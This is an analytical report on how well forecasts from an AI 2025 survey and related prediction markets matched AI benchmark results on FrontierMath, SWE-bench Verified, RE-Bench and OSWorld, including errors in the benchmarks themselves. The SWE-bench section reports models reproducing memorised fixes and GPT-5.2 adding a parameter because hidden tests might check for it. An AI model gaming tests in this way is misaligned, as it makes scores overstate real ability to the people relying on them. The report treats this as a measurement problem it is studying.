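Epoch AI's 18.7% matters more for the later group because the final 40.7% also came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why the two organizations' results differed. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI tested on an early set of 180 and Epoch AI on the later set of 290. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests and could not say which reason was right.

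This mismatch accounts for perhaps half of the later group's overprediction. Their median forecast of about 51% was 27 points above the 24% on the sheet. The same gain from 18.7% would have given about 46%, five points too high.

By December 2025 the two organisations' figures had converged. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is one problem out of 290 fewer than the score used to resolve the survey question. That score evidently came from the same family of models, as Aigazine, a news site, reported scores above 40% for two settings of GPT-5.2. The choice of measurement therefore makes little difference to the survey's final score, though it does affect the baseline.

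On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI also began allowing models ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), because more and more models were running out before they had finished. It then retested a selection of recent models. The record of 29% reported in October predated this change, so some of the rise to 40.7% may be due to the larger allowance. Respondents could not have foreseen the change. Without it, the final score might have been lower, which would have made the later group's forecasts less accurate.

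Technical failures, on the other hand, could hardly have changed the result. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November, and Epoch AI had marked ten of its 290 answers as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. If it had solved all ten, it would have scored about 41%.

### Why the later forecasts were too high

The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had made the same mistake on a larger scale. In May 2025 he wrote that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

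He had reasoned from the difficulty of the problems, roughly a quarter of which are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. If models learned to solve most of the graduate problems in addition to the undergraduate ones, they would score close to 75%. Simulations based on the few results then available also suggested a high score.

Looking back, he gives two explanations for the miss. The first is that the difficulty levels do not cleanly separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, without the full reasoning the problem's author intended. A model that solves some research problems may also fail on easier ones, so one cannot predict its score by adding up the levels from the easiest.

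His second explanation is that he gave too much weight to o3's single jump, which took the record from 2% to about 25% within about a month of the benchmark's release, when judging how fast scores would rise. He thinks the survey's later respondents did the same to a lesser degree. A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had warned against drawing large conclusions from OpenAI's scores on this test. Its author noted that OpenAI had got its models to score 32% on FrontierMath, but that they seemed to go in circles on much easier competition problems for ninth-graders.

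The o3 announcement strongly moved opinion on prediction markets. Manifold's first market on the question had a single top bracket for everything from 30% to 100%, which made sense when the record was 2%. After the announcement, traders put 89% on that bracket, and Manifold had to open a new market with finer divisions. Early in the new market, when it had 14 traders, they gave a 59% chance to a score above 50% and 12% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell. By a later snapshot, with 113 traders, they had moved too far the other way, giving a 57% chance to a score below 35% and 9% to the correct range.

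The copy on Metaculus was just as unstable. The estimate in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was 14% with five forecasters. With fifteen, the median was 65.7%, and the result was later below even the lower quartile of 52%. With 22, the estimate was 42.4%, close to the outcome. Such small groups are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed, but in both places estimates went from too low to too high, much as they did in the survey. A forecaster with one or two data points on a new benchmark has little to extrapolate from, and each new record can change the forecast by tens of percentage points.

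### Errors in the problems

The 40.7% score behind all of these verdicts was not a fair measure of what models could do. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released on 12 June, reported that 42% of the problems across all four tiers had needed attention. In the three original tiers, which the survey question was about, Epoch AI corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed five.

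Errors in the official answers lowered scores because models got no credit for correct solutions to the affected problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the corrected set, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

Epoch AI said it had also added corrected scores for some notable older models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 67% for that model, 56% for GPT-5 Pro and 34% for Claude Opus 4.5, evidently on the corrected version of Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, so a model available before the survey's deadline could already solve about two-thirds of the problems, not two-fifths.

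The size of the change is plausible. If no model could get credit on the 43% of problems with errors, the highest possible score on the original set was about 57%. A score of 40.7% would then mean the model had solved 71% of the sound problems, close to the 67% on the corrected set. The errors also cast doubt on Epoch AI's October 2025 conclusion that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of models at the time. Many of the others may have been out of reach only because the answer key was wrong.

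The correction does not change how the survey question resolved. When Neyman asked what would happen if FrontierMath changed, Eli Lifland replied that the survey would use the original problems, and by June 2026 the deadline had long passed. But the correction greatly changes how the forecasts compare with what models could do.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Forecast | Error against the original 40.7% | Error against the corrected 67% |
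|---|---|---|---|
| Median before o3 | about 11% | +30 | +56 |
| Median of all respondents | 40% | +0.7 | +27 |
| Median after o3 | about 51% | −10 | +16 |
| Epoch AI researcher's upper figure, May 2025 | 75% | −34 | −8 |

Both groups in the survey forecast too low, based on the corrected figures. The researcher was right to expect a score clearly above 50%, and his reasoning from difficulty levels looks much better than he thought in his review.

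The later group may not have underestimated progress, though. Its members started from o3's score of 24%, which the same errors had lowered, and they would surely have forecast more if they had seen a corrected baseline. The correction raised GPT-5.2's score by a factor of about 1.65. If o3's score had risen by the same factor, the baseline would have been about 40%. Scaling up the later group's median forecast in the same way gives 84%, which is higher than the actual result of 67%.

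Which comparison is better depends on how respondents arrived at their numbers. Those who judged from the mathematics that models would be able to solve half of these problems were too pessimistic, but those who extended the line from 2% to 24% were too optimistic about the pace. The errors in the problems don't justify that optimism, because they affected both ends of the line. The earlier group's forecasts were too low by either comparison.

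Before the correction, AI Futures Project judged that the survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks. For FrontierMath, that judgement still holds for the published score. But the near-exact 40% forecast is much weaker evidence that people had anticipated how good AI systems would become at mathematics, because its accuracy depended on a particular mix of early and late respondents and on a test in which more than two-fifths of the problems had errors.

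### Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems, two public and 48 used for testing. The survey had already closed, and its question did not cover these problems. Scores on them show how fast AI performance rose after the survey's deadline.

| Date | System | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | original | 6.25% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
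| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% |

The first figure, three problems out of 48, comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its eleven traders gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance that it would be between 20% and 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, within the range they thought most likely. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%. That would have put the record in a range to which the traders had given a 5% chance. Epoch AI had to enter the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out. Anyone settling a question about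 the year-end record would have had to decide whether to count a model released before the deadline but tested after it.

A single run on 48 problems is also a coarse measure, because each problem is worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

The jump from 38% to 88% came partly from the correction, in which Epoch AI repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, but most of it came from better models. On the corrected problems, GPT-5 Pro scored 20%, up from 13%, and GPT-5.2 scored 32%. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the same problems six months after GPT-5.2 came out. This 56-point gain was larger than the full-year gain on any percentage-scored benchmark in the AI 2025 survey.

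Another possible explanation is that companies had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should have done better on the 28 problems than on the other 20, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 50% of the others. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, but neither of its differences is statistically significant. The model that made the largest jump, Claude Fable 5, is also from a different company, Anthropic.

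Some solutions were still easier than the problem-writers had intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. The answer counted because the rules allow web searches. Shortcuts like this make a problem's official difficulty a poor guide to when a model will solve it. By June 2026, the tiers no longer predicted the best model's scores, which were 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

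When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the record was three problems solved. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on the corrected tier, so no later system can score higher.

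## Software engineering and machine-learning research tasks

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the AI 2025 survey's median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents expected the best system to solve 88% of the 500 tasks by the end of 2025. The best score was 80.9%, or about 35 fewer tasks. Anthropic reported this score for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's collection of published results.

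Traders in two versions of Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* disagreed about whether the score would reach 85%. In the cash-prize version, which apparently closed in February 2025, 15 traders gave a 58% chance to a score of 85% or more and a 24% chance to a score between 75% and 85%, where the result fell. In one snapshot of the play-money version, traders gave that range a 59% chance.

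### Why respondents expected almost 90%

Some respondents told the organisers that these coding tasks were especially well suited to reasoning models. Most of the tasks are small. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the annotators put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour. AI Digest showed respondents a chart of these estimates. A respondent who expected models to complete every task estimated at under an hour, and none of the longer ones, would have forecast a score of 91%.

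The time estimates were probably too low. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the quickest category, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that some of the "15-minute" fixes were harder than respondents had reason to think.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test whose longer tasks also come from the history of real software projects, support the respondents' view of reasoning models. A later OpenAI post reports that leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks in eight months. Experts also underpredicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, the competitive programming test. Forecasters therefore did not overestimate AI coding in general, and the lower-than-forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified need a narrower explanation.

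Other respondents expected a high score because AI companies work hard on this benchmark. Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to push the score up. Part of that work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools for searching and editing files. Brand and Denain found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with an ordinary scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. The best accepted score rose from 62% at the end of 2024 to 70% by May 2025, so better scaffolding may account for most of that gain.

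The respondents were right about the effort, but it had started before the survey. The 55% baseline came from the Amazon Q Developer Agent, a commercial coding product rather than a bare model. Companies had already made some of the easier improvements, so respondents could not count on the same gains again in 2025.

The third argument was that the record, which some respondents put at 72%, had reached the steep part of the S-curve. If the curve is logistic, its slope at a score of *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so the curve is steepest at 50%, which a record of 72% had already passed. Its slope is still about 80% of the maximum at 72%, but only about 42% at 88%.

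The S-curve was nevertheless a reasonable guide, although respondents expected faster progress along it. The record rose by 1.24 in log-odds over the year, but reaching 88% from the 55% baseline required a rise of 1.79. At the actual pace, the record would have reached 88% in the second quarter of 2026, as it did.

Epoch AI thought all three arguments were broadly correct and found it slightly puzzling that the score was not closer to 90%. It suggested that models might still fail at some problems, or that the miss was due to chance, and did not think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of it.

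### The disputed starting score

The respondents also disagreed about what the current record was. Some started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which Binksmith and colleagues did not accept as a record. Some of those with lower forecasts started from 55%, probably because they had answered before the organisers updated the reference figures. The best score accepted under the survey's rules was 62% by the end of December.

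For respondents who started from o3's score, this mistake could account for nearly all of the miss. Someone who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a gain of about 16 points. Adding the same gain to 62% gives 78.3%, slightly below the actual result. Holding the gain in log-odds constant instead gives 82.5%, slightly above it. By May 2025 OpenAI had released o3 and the best accepted score was still 70%, so 71.7% was too high a starting point.

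Respondents who started from 55% had to expect a gain of 33 points to reach 88%. The actual gain was 26, so the starting score does not explain their error. Epoch AI does not report how many respondents used each figure, so it is unknown how much of the median's error came from the starting score and how much from overestimating progress. The two groups pulled the median in opposite directions. If everyone had used o3's figure, the median would probably have been above 88% and the error larger.

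The AI 2027 scenario made a similar mistake over a shorter period. It projected that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and AI Futures Project later called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". The scenario's starting figure was close to o3's 71.7% and about two points above the best result that Binksmith and colleagues accepted in May. Starting from 70% would have made little difference, because the same 13-point gain would still have produced a forecast of 83%. The scenario's main error was to expect so large a gain within a few months, when the best score was already rising more slowly than before.

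### Faulty tests

Epoch AI doubted that the record had stalled near 80% because the remaining tasks were impossible. It estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and the many models it had run itself had together solved 87% of the tasks.

Brand and Denain produced the first estimate of the benchmark's error rate in June 2025. They took the top five submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound. Applying the same rate to the other unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. If tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved were faulty just as often, the rate would be about 10%.

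OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes a larger audit that found more faults. It covered 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

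The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the task description did not mention. In one case the original programmers had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test tried to load it by name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work outside the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

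The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not pass consistently, not to the whole benchmark. On the other tasks, o3 passed consistently, so their tests must accept at least some correct solutions. But 16% is well above Brand and Denain's upper bound. OpenAI used more reviewers, and it counted tasks that a fault made extremely difficult as well as those it made impossible. Epoch AI's reference page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed" but still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%.

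If no system could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The survey's median forecast of 88% would then have been unattainable, and 80.9% would have been close to the maximum. Models from several companies scored within a point of each other, which is consistent with such a limit. The website There's An AI For That lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, and 80.2% for M2.5 from the Chinese company MiniMax.

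Epoch AI's figure of 87% is evidence against such a low ceiling, but it does not show that one system could have scored 87%. If a test requires a particular function name, one of many models may happen to choose it, but a single model with one attempt per task would have to guess right every time. On the other hand, the 87% predates February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and scores improved significantly, so models might have solved more tasks with better software.

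### Tasks the models had seen before

Models can also pass a faulty test by reproducing an answer from their training data. All the tasks come from twelve public Python projects. Nearly half of the tasks come from one of these, the web framework Django, and half of the problem reports date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain had warned that models had probably been trained on both the projects and the repairs, because AI companies train models on public code.

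OpenAI found evidence of this in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, and it added one because hidden tests might check for it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model graded how much each answer revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition the original programmer added to fix one bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the repair and its line numbers. GPT-5 could see the original repairs and might have given answers away, so OpenAI used a second judge to rule this out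 in the strongest cases.

OpenAI had an interest in moving attention away from a benchmark on which Anthropic held the record, but it included its own model among the contaminated ones and published examples that anyone can compare with the original code. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

Faulty tests therefore lowered the 80.9% record and memory raised it, and we can only estimate the net effect. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 405 of the 500 tasks. If it passed 31 of the 82 faulty ones, as GPT-5.2 did, it solved about 374 of the remaining 418, or 89%. Its score on the sound tasks would exceed 88% as long as it passed fewer than 37 of the faulty ones. These estimates assume that the tasks OpenAI did not audit are all sound and that memory did not help with them, so 89% is probably somewhat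 generous.

The median forecast looks accurate here only because the baseline, which the faults had also lowered, has not been corrected. The FrontierMath comparison had the same problem. If the Amazon system passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, its score rises from 55% to 66% when they are excluded. Adding the gain in log-odds that respondents had predicted gives a forecast of 92%, against a result of about 89%. On these assumptions the forecast was still too high, but the error in log-odds falls from 0.55 to about 0.3.

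### Scores in 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have passed the supposed ceiling. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table of scores from April, lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

| Date | System | Best score or near it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55% |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% |
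| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

Nobody outside the companies has confirmed most of these figures. LLM Stats classes all 99 results on its list as self-reported and none as verified. The collections also disagree on some scores, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which is 80.6% in one and 78.8% in another. But a two-point difference would not affect the main finding that the record rose by 13 points in the first four months of 2026 after not changing over the winter.

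Epoch AI was therefore right that scores above 81% were possible despite the faulty tasks. At 95%, Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have been better at guessing what hidden tests required, for example by following a project's naming habits. It may also have remembered more of the original fixes. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the benchmark because it believed that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training.

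AI systems reached the survey's forecast of 88% a little over three months after the deadline, and AI 2027's forecast of 85% about nine months after the middle of 2025. Both forecasts were too high, but three months is a small error for the survey, which was conducted about a year ahead. The last few percentage points also depended on tasks that a good programmer could fail through no fault of their own. The survey's miss is therefore poor evidence that respondents had overestimated how well AI systems would write code.

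The 80.9% score should not be read as the share of real bugs that AI systems could fix, either. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs they reviewed that had passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in such decisions. The repairs came from systems built between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025. METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on the systems' ability because, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The tests were too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, so respondents had to predict the effect of both to predict the score.

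### RE-Bench

The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was 1.1, and the question resolved at 1.13. Two of RE-Bench's seven tasks measure how fast a program runs, three measure a model's prediction error, and two measure how often a system wins or succeeds. METR therefore converted each result to a scale from 0 (the starting code) to 1 (the expert's solution) before averaging.

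METR tested 70 skilled engineers and researchers on the benchmark and found that they scored much higher with more time. With two hours, the median person scored 0.05 and someone at the 90th percentile scored 0.20. With eight hours, those scores rose to 0.66 and 1.22. The best AI systems scored about 0.6 at the end of 2024, so the median respondent expected them to go from slightly below the median eight-hour score to most of the way towards the 90th-percentile one.

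The highest possible score is uncertain. Epoch AI's figure of 1.82 is the average of estimated ceilings for the seven tasks, which range from 1.25 to 2.53 and assume a person has a week to work. Binksmith and colleagues put the limit at about 1.5 to 1.8 within a week and around 2.0 with unlimited time. The respondents who forecast more than 1.82 were therefore very unlikely to be right, but a score such as 1.9 was not impossible.

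Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that the tasks suited reasoning models, gave quick feedback and would attract a lot of optimisation. Much the same argument led respondents to overestimate scores on SWE-bench Verified. Those who forecast below 0.9 gave little argument, and one described their forecast as a naive guess. Those in between extended past trends, but reached different answers depending on which data they used.

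Smaller groups guessed both too low and too high. The 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) estimated 0.933, below the correct range of 1.0 to 1.2. On Manifold, the six traders in a cash-prize copy of the question thought a score between 1.2 and 1.4 most likely, at 28%, and gave the correct range 20%.

The score of 1.13 came from Google's own tests, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro was allowed 16 two-hour attempts at each task, as o1-preview was when it scored 0.60 in 2024, so the two results are reasonably comparable, although the systems used different scaffolds. Google ran 24 attempts at each task, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random and took the best score from each draw. For one task, it used the average instead because the system cannot see its own score and therefore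 cannot pick its best attempt.

Google left out two tasks because they need internet access: fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions, and building a scaffold for programming contest problems. Including them could have changed the average by more than the forecast's error of 0.03. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0.6 on both, its average over all seven tasks would have been about 0.98, which is 0.12 below the forecast. If it had scored 1.5 on both, the average would have been about 1.24, which is 0.14 above the forecast. Google also presented the results as a chart and gave no overall average in its text, so the organisers probably worked out the 1.13 from the bars.

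The gain was also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Google's previous models on three of the five tasks and scored roughly twice as high on the other two. A forecaster could predict the average almost exactly without foreseeing that most of the improvement would come from two tasks. Google concluded that the combined result was still substantially below the level at which it would start to worry about AI automating its research.

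## Computer-use and cybersecurity tasks

The AI 2025 survey's median forecast was clearly too low on two benchmarks. Respondents expected the best system to complete 60% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, and the question resolved at 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of security competition problems, they expected 62%, and the best system solved 82%. However, the OSWorld result depends on how the organisers applied their rules, and a wrong starting score may account for about half of the Cybench miss.

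### The system behind the OSWorld result

When Epoch AI analyzed the survey, the OSWorld result was 66.3%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5 working alone. The corrected figure of 72.6% evidently belongs to Agent S3, a program from Simular that lets language models operate a computer. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's official results, lists that score for Agent S3 using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2025.

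The result was easy to overlook because the official leaderboard first showed a list of single models without added tools, the best of which had reached only 62.9% in 2025. At least one trader in the Manifold market on the question had not noticed the longer list. The survey asked about any AI system, so Agent S3 was eligible, and the market resolved to the 70–80% range on 17 January 2026.

It is less clear whether Agent S3 met the survey's other conditions. It tried each task ten times, and a judging component compared the attempts and picked one, as described in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025). The survey's rules barred systems from submitting several attempts to the official grader and keeping the best, because the students who set the human score apparently had one try each and could not see the grader. A Manifold trader argued that Agent S3 complied because it was not told which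 attempt was correct. That is a fair reading of the rule, but the extra attempts helped a great deal. With one attempt per task, Agent S3 running on Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% over five runs.

Computing costs may also have exceeded the survey's limit. The students took about two minutes on a typical task, for which a person paid $30 an hour would earn $1. Ten attempts of up to 100 steps each, with a leading model choosing the steps, could easily cost more than that. The leaderboard does not list costs, so nobody can check this from the published results.

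If the organisers had excluded systems that choose among several attempts, the record would have been 67.1%, which an agent from the software company UiPath reached on 24 December. The median forecast would then have been about 7 points too low instead of 12.6.

### The revised version of OSWorld

Agent S3 was also scored on a different version of OSWorld from the one respondents had read about. OSWorld's developers, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, released a repaired version on 28 July 2025. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on more than 300 reported problems. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. One needed an export function that an internet speed-test site had removed, and a car-rental site had begun requiring visitors to prove that they were human. Other tasks had been faulty from the start. The instructions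 for joining two data files didn't specify how to handle the header rows, so the repaired grader had to accept every sensible way of joining them.

Accounts differ on how extensive the repairs were. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the graders, to keep scores comparable, and reworded tasks only when necessary. Epoch AI had one researcher inspect every task and found that the July update had also changed most of the instructions. Changing either a grader or an instruction can turn a failure into a pass.

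Many of the reports came from companies that compete on the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Simular. A company has more reason to report a grader that rejects its correct answers than one that accepts its wrong ones, so the repairs may have raised scores slightly more than they should have. Some lenient graders remained. In one task, the user asks the system to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

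Epoch AI found that the test's developers had edited about another 10% of the instructions after July, and that about 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the coming weekend, and its grader looks for items at exact positions in the code of a travel site's page. If the layout changes, no system can pass. Even two scores on the revised version, recorded a few months apart, may therefore come from slightly different tests.

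A Manifold trader had earlier asked Eli Lifland, who decided how the survey's questions resolved, whether scores on the revised version should count. Lifland replied that the question should resolve based on the original, and that if its developers could not supply a score, he would estimate one or cancel the question. But the 72.6% is a score on the revised version, so the organisers evidently accepted it.

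Only a few systems have scores on both versions, and which version was easier varied by system. The Manifold traders compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model behind Operator, OpenAI's computer-using product.

| System | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26–28% | about 36% |
| OpenAI's Operator model, up to 50 steps | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| OpenAI's Operator model, up to 100 steps | 36% | 30.5% |

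If the revision had raised every system's score by eight points, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agent S3 would have scored about 65% on the original version, and the median forecast would still have been five points too low. UiPath's single-attempt score would have been about 59%, and the forecast would have been almost exact. If the revision had lowered every score, as it did for Operator, the forecast would have been even further below the actual scores. The respondents probably forecast too low a score, but 12.6 points is much too precise an estimate of their error.

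### Comparison with the human score

Simular (2025) announced that its agent had outperformed humans, based on a score of 72.6% against the students' 72.36%. The difference is about one task out of the 361 that agents normally attempt. *OSWorld*, the benchmark's project page, allows testers to leave out eight more tasks that need Google Drive. Agent S3's score also comes from a single run, and its results with one attempt per task varied by about a percentage point between runs.

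The students worked on the original tasks, and XLANG Lab kept their score as the human estimate for the revised version. Some of the ambiguous instructions and faulty graders that the lab fixed must have lowered the students' score too, so people would probably score higher on the revised tasks. The students had also never used the software. So an agent with ten attempts at the revised tasks came close to the score of novices with one attempt at the somewhat more flawed originals.

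The survey's median forecast of 60% implied that AI systems would close about three-quarters of the gap between the old record of 24.5% and the students' score, but they closed the whole gap.

### Engineering effort or weak vision

Respondents disagreed about why computers were hard for AI systems to use. Those with high forecasts saw OSWorld as an engineering problem whose obstacles researchers would remove one by one with time. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required a model to understand what was on the screen, and language models had been weak at interpreting images.

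Events in 2025 mostly supported the first group. OpenAI's o3 scored only 23.0% on the revised test on its own. Simular's earlier Agent S2.5 used the same model and scored 56.0%, and another program built around o3 scored 53.1%. Better software around the model had more than doubled its score. Respondents had been wrong when they applied the same argument about effort to SWE-bench Verified, where companies had already made many of the easy improvements before the survey opened. OSWorld was a newer target, and more of the easy improvements remained.

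Another reason the worry about vision was overstated, according to Epoch AI, is that many OSWorld tasks hardly require a system to look at windows and buttons. Few respondents would have known this. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a system can replace much of the clicking with short programs. For example, a model can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python instead of clicking through menus. The grader checks only the final state of the computer, so both methods earn full marks.

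This explains only part of the result. If a system completed all of the 45% of tasks that it could largely script, it would still need about half of the remaining tasks to reach 72.6%. Without a special channel for running code, UiPath's agent scored 67.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, both above the median forecast. These systems may still have used shortcuts, since Epoch AI saw an earlier Claude model install spreadsheet packages even though it had no coding tool. But the low forecasters seem to have misjudged both how quickly models would learn to work from a screen and how much the test would require it.

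Neither argument covers a third difficulty, working out what the user wants. Most tasks take fewer than ten actions, and Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised how often understanding the instruction was the hardest part. They disagreed about one request to align text boxes on a set of slides, because it could mean moving the boxes or only the text inside them.

Smaller groups of forecasters had expected higher scores. Nine traders in a cash-prize copy of the question on Manifold, which closed in February 2025, put the midpoint of their forecast between 70% and 80%. A few months later, eleven forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 72.3%, with half the probability in their combined forecast between 62.9% and 82.3%. The Metaculus forecasters had seen several months of progress that the survey's respondents had not, and a group of eleven can be right by luck, but they made their forecast with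 half the year still to go.

### AI 2027's forecast for OSWorld

In April 2025, the AI 2027 scenario predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of the year, up from Operator's 38%. This forecast was more demanding than the survey's. The scenario put the score of a typical skilled non-expert at 70%.

| Date in 2025 | System | Score on the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | GTA1 with o3 | 53.1% |
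| 31 July | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 56.0% |
| 4 August | CoACT-1 | 60.8% |
| 3 October | GTA1 with GPT-5 | 63.4% |
| 4 October | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | 69.9% |
| 11 December | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 72.6% |

According to this record, the best system was about four points below 65% at the end of August and passed 65% in early October. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from October, concluded that the scenario had been accurate and only weeks late. A commenter replied that a delay of a month or more is substantial for a forecast made about four months ahead, and that it means progress was at least 20% slower than predicted.

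Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had referred to the original OSWorld, while the post used scores from the revised version. He noted how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score had risen with the revision and estimated that the record on the original was only about 55.6%, well below the scenario's prediction. The post's author replied that Operator's score had fallen with the revision, and that skilled people scored about 70% on both versions. The drop in Operator's score persuaded the commenter to withdraw his claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted. The human scores were weak evidence that the two versions were similarly difficult, because XLANG Lab had only carried the original score over.

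The change of version affects the starting score as well as the result. The scenario predicted a gain of 27 points, from 38% to 65%. The gain from 38% on the original version to 60.8% on the revised one is about 23 points, or 84% of the prediction. But Operator scored only about 31% on the revised version, and from that score the gain is about 30 points, slightly more than predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 35.8% on the revised version, is probably a fairer starting point because it was also available when the scenario appeared. From its score, the gain is 25 points, or 93% of the prediction.

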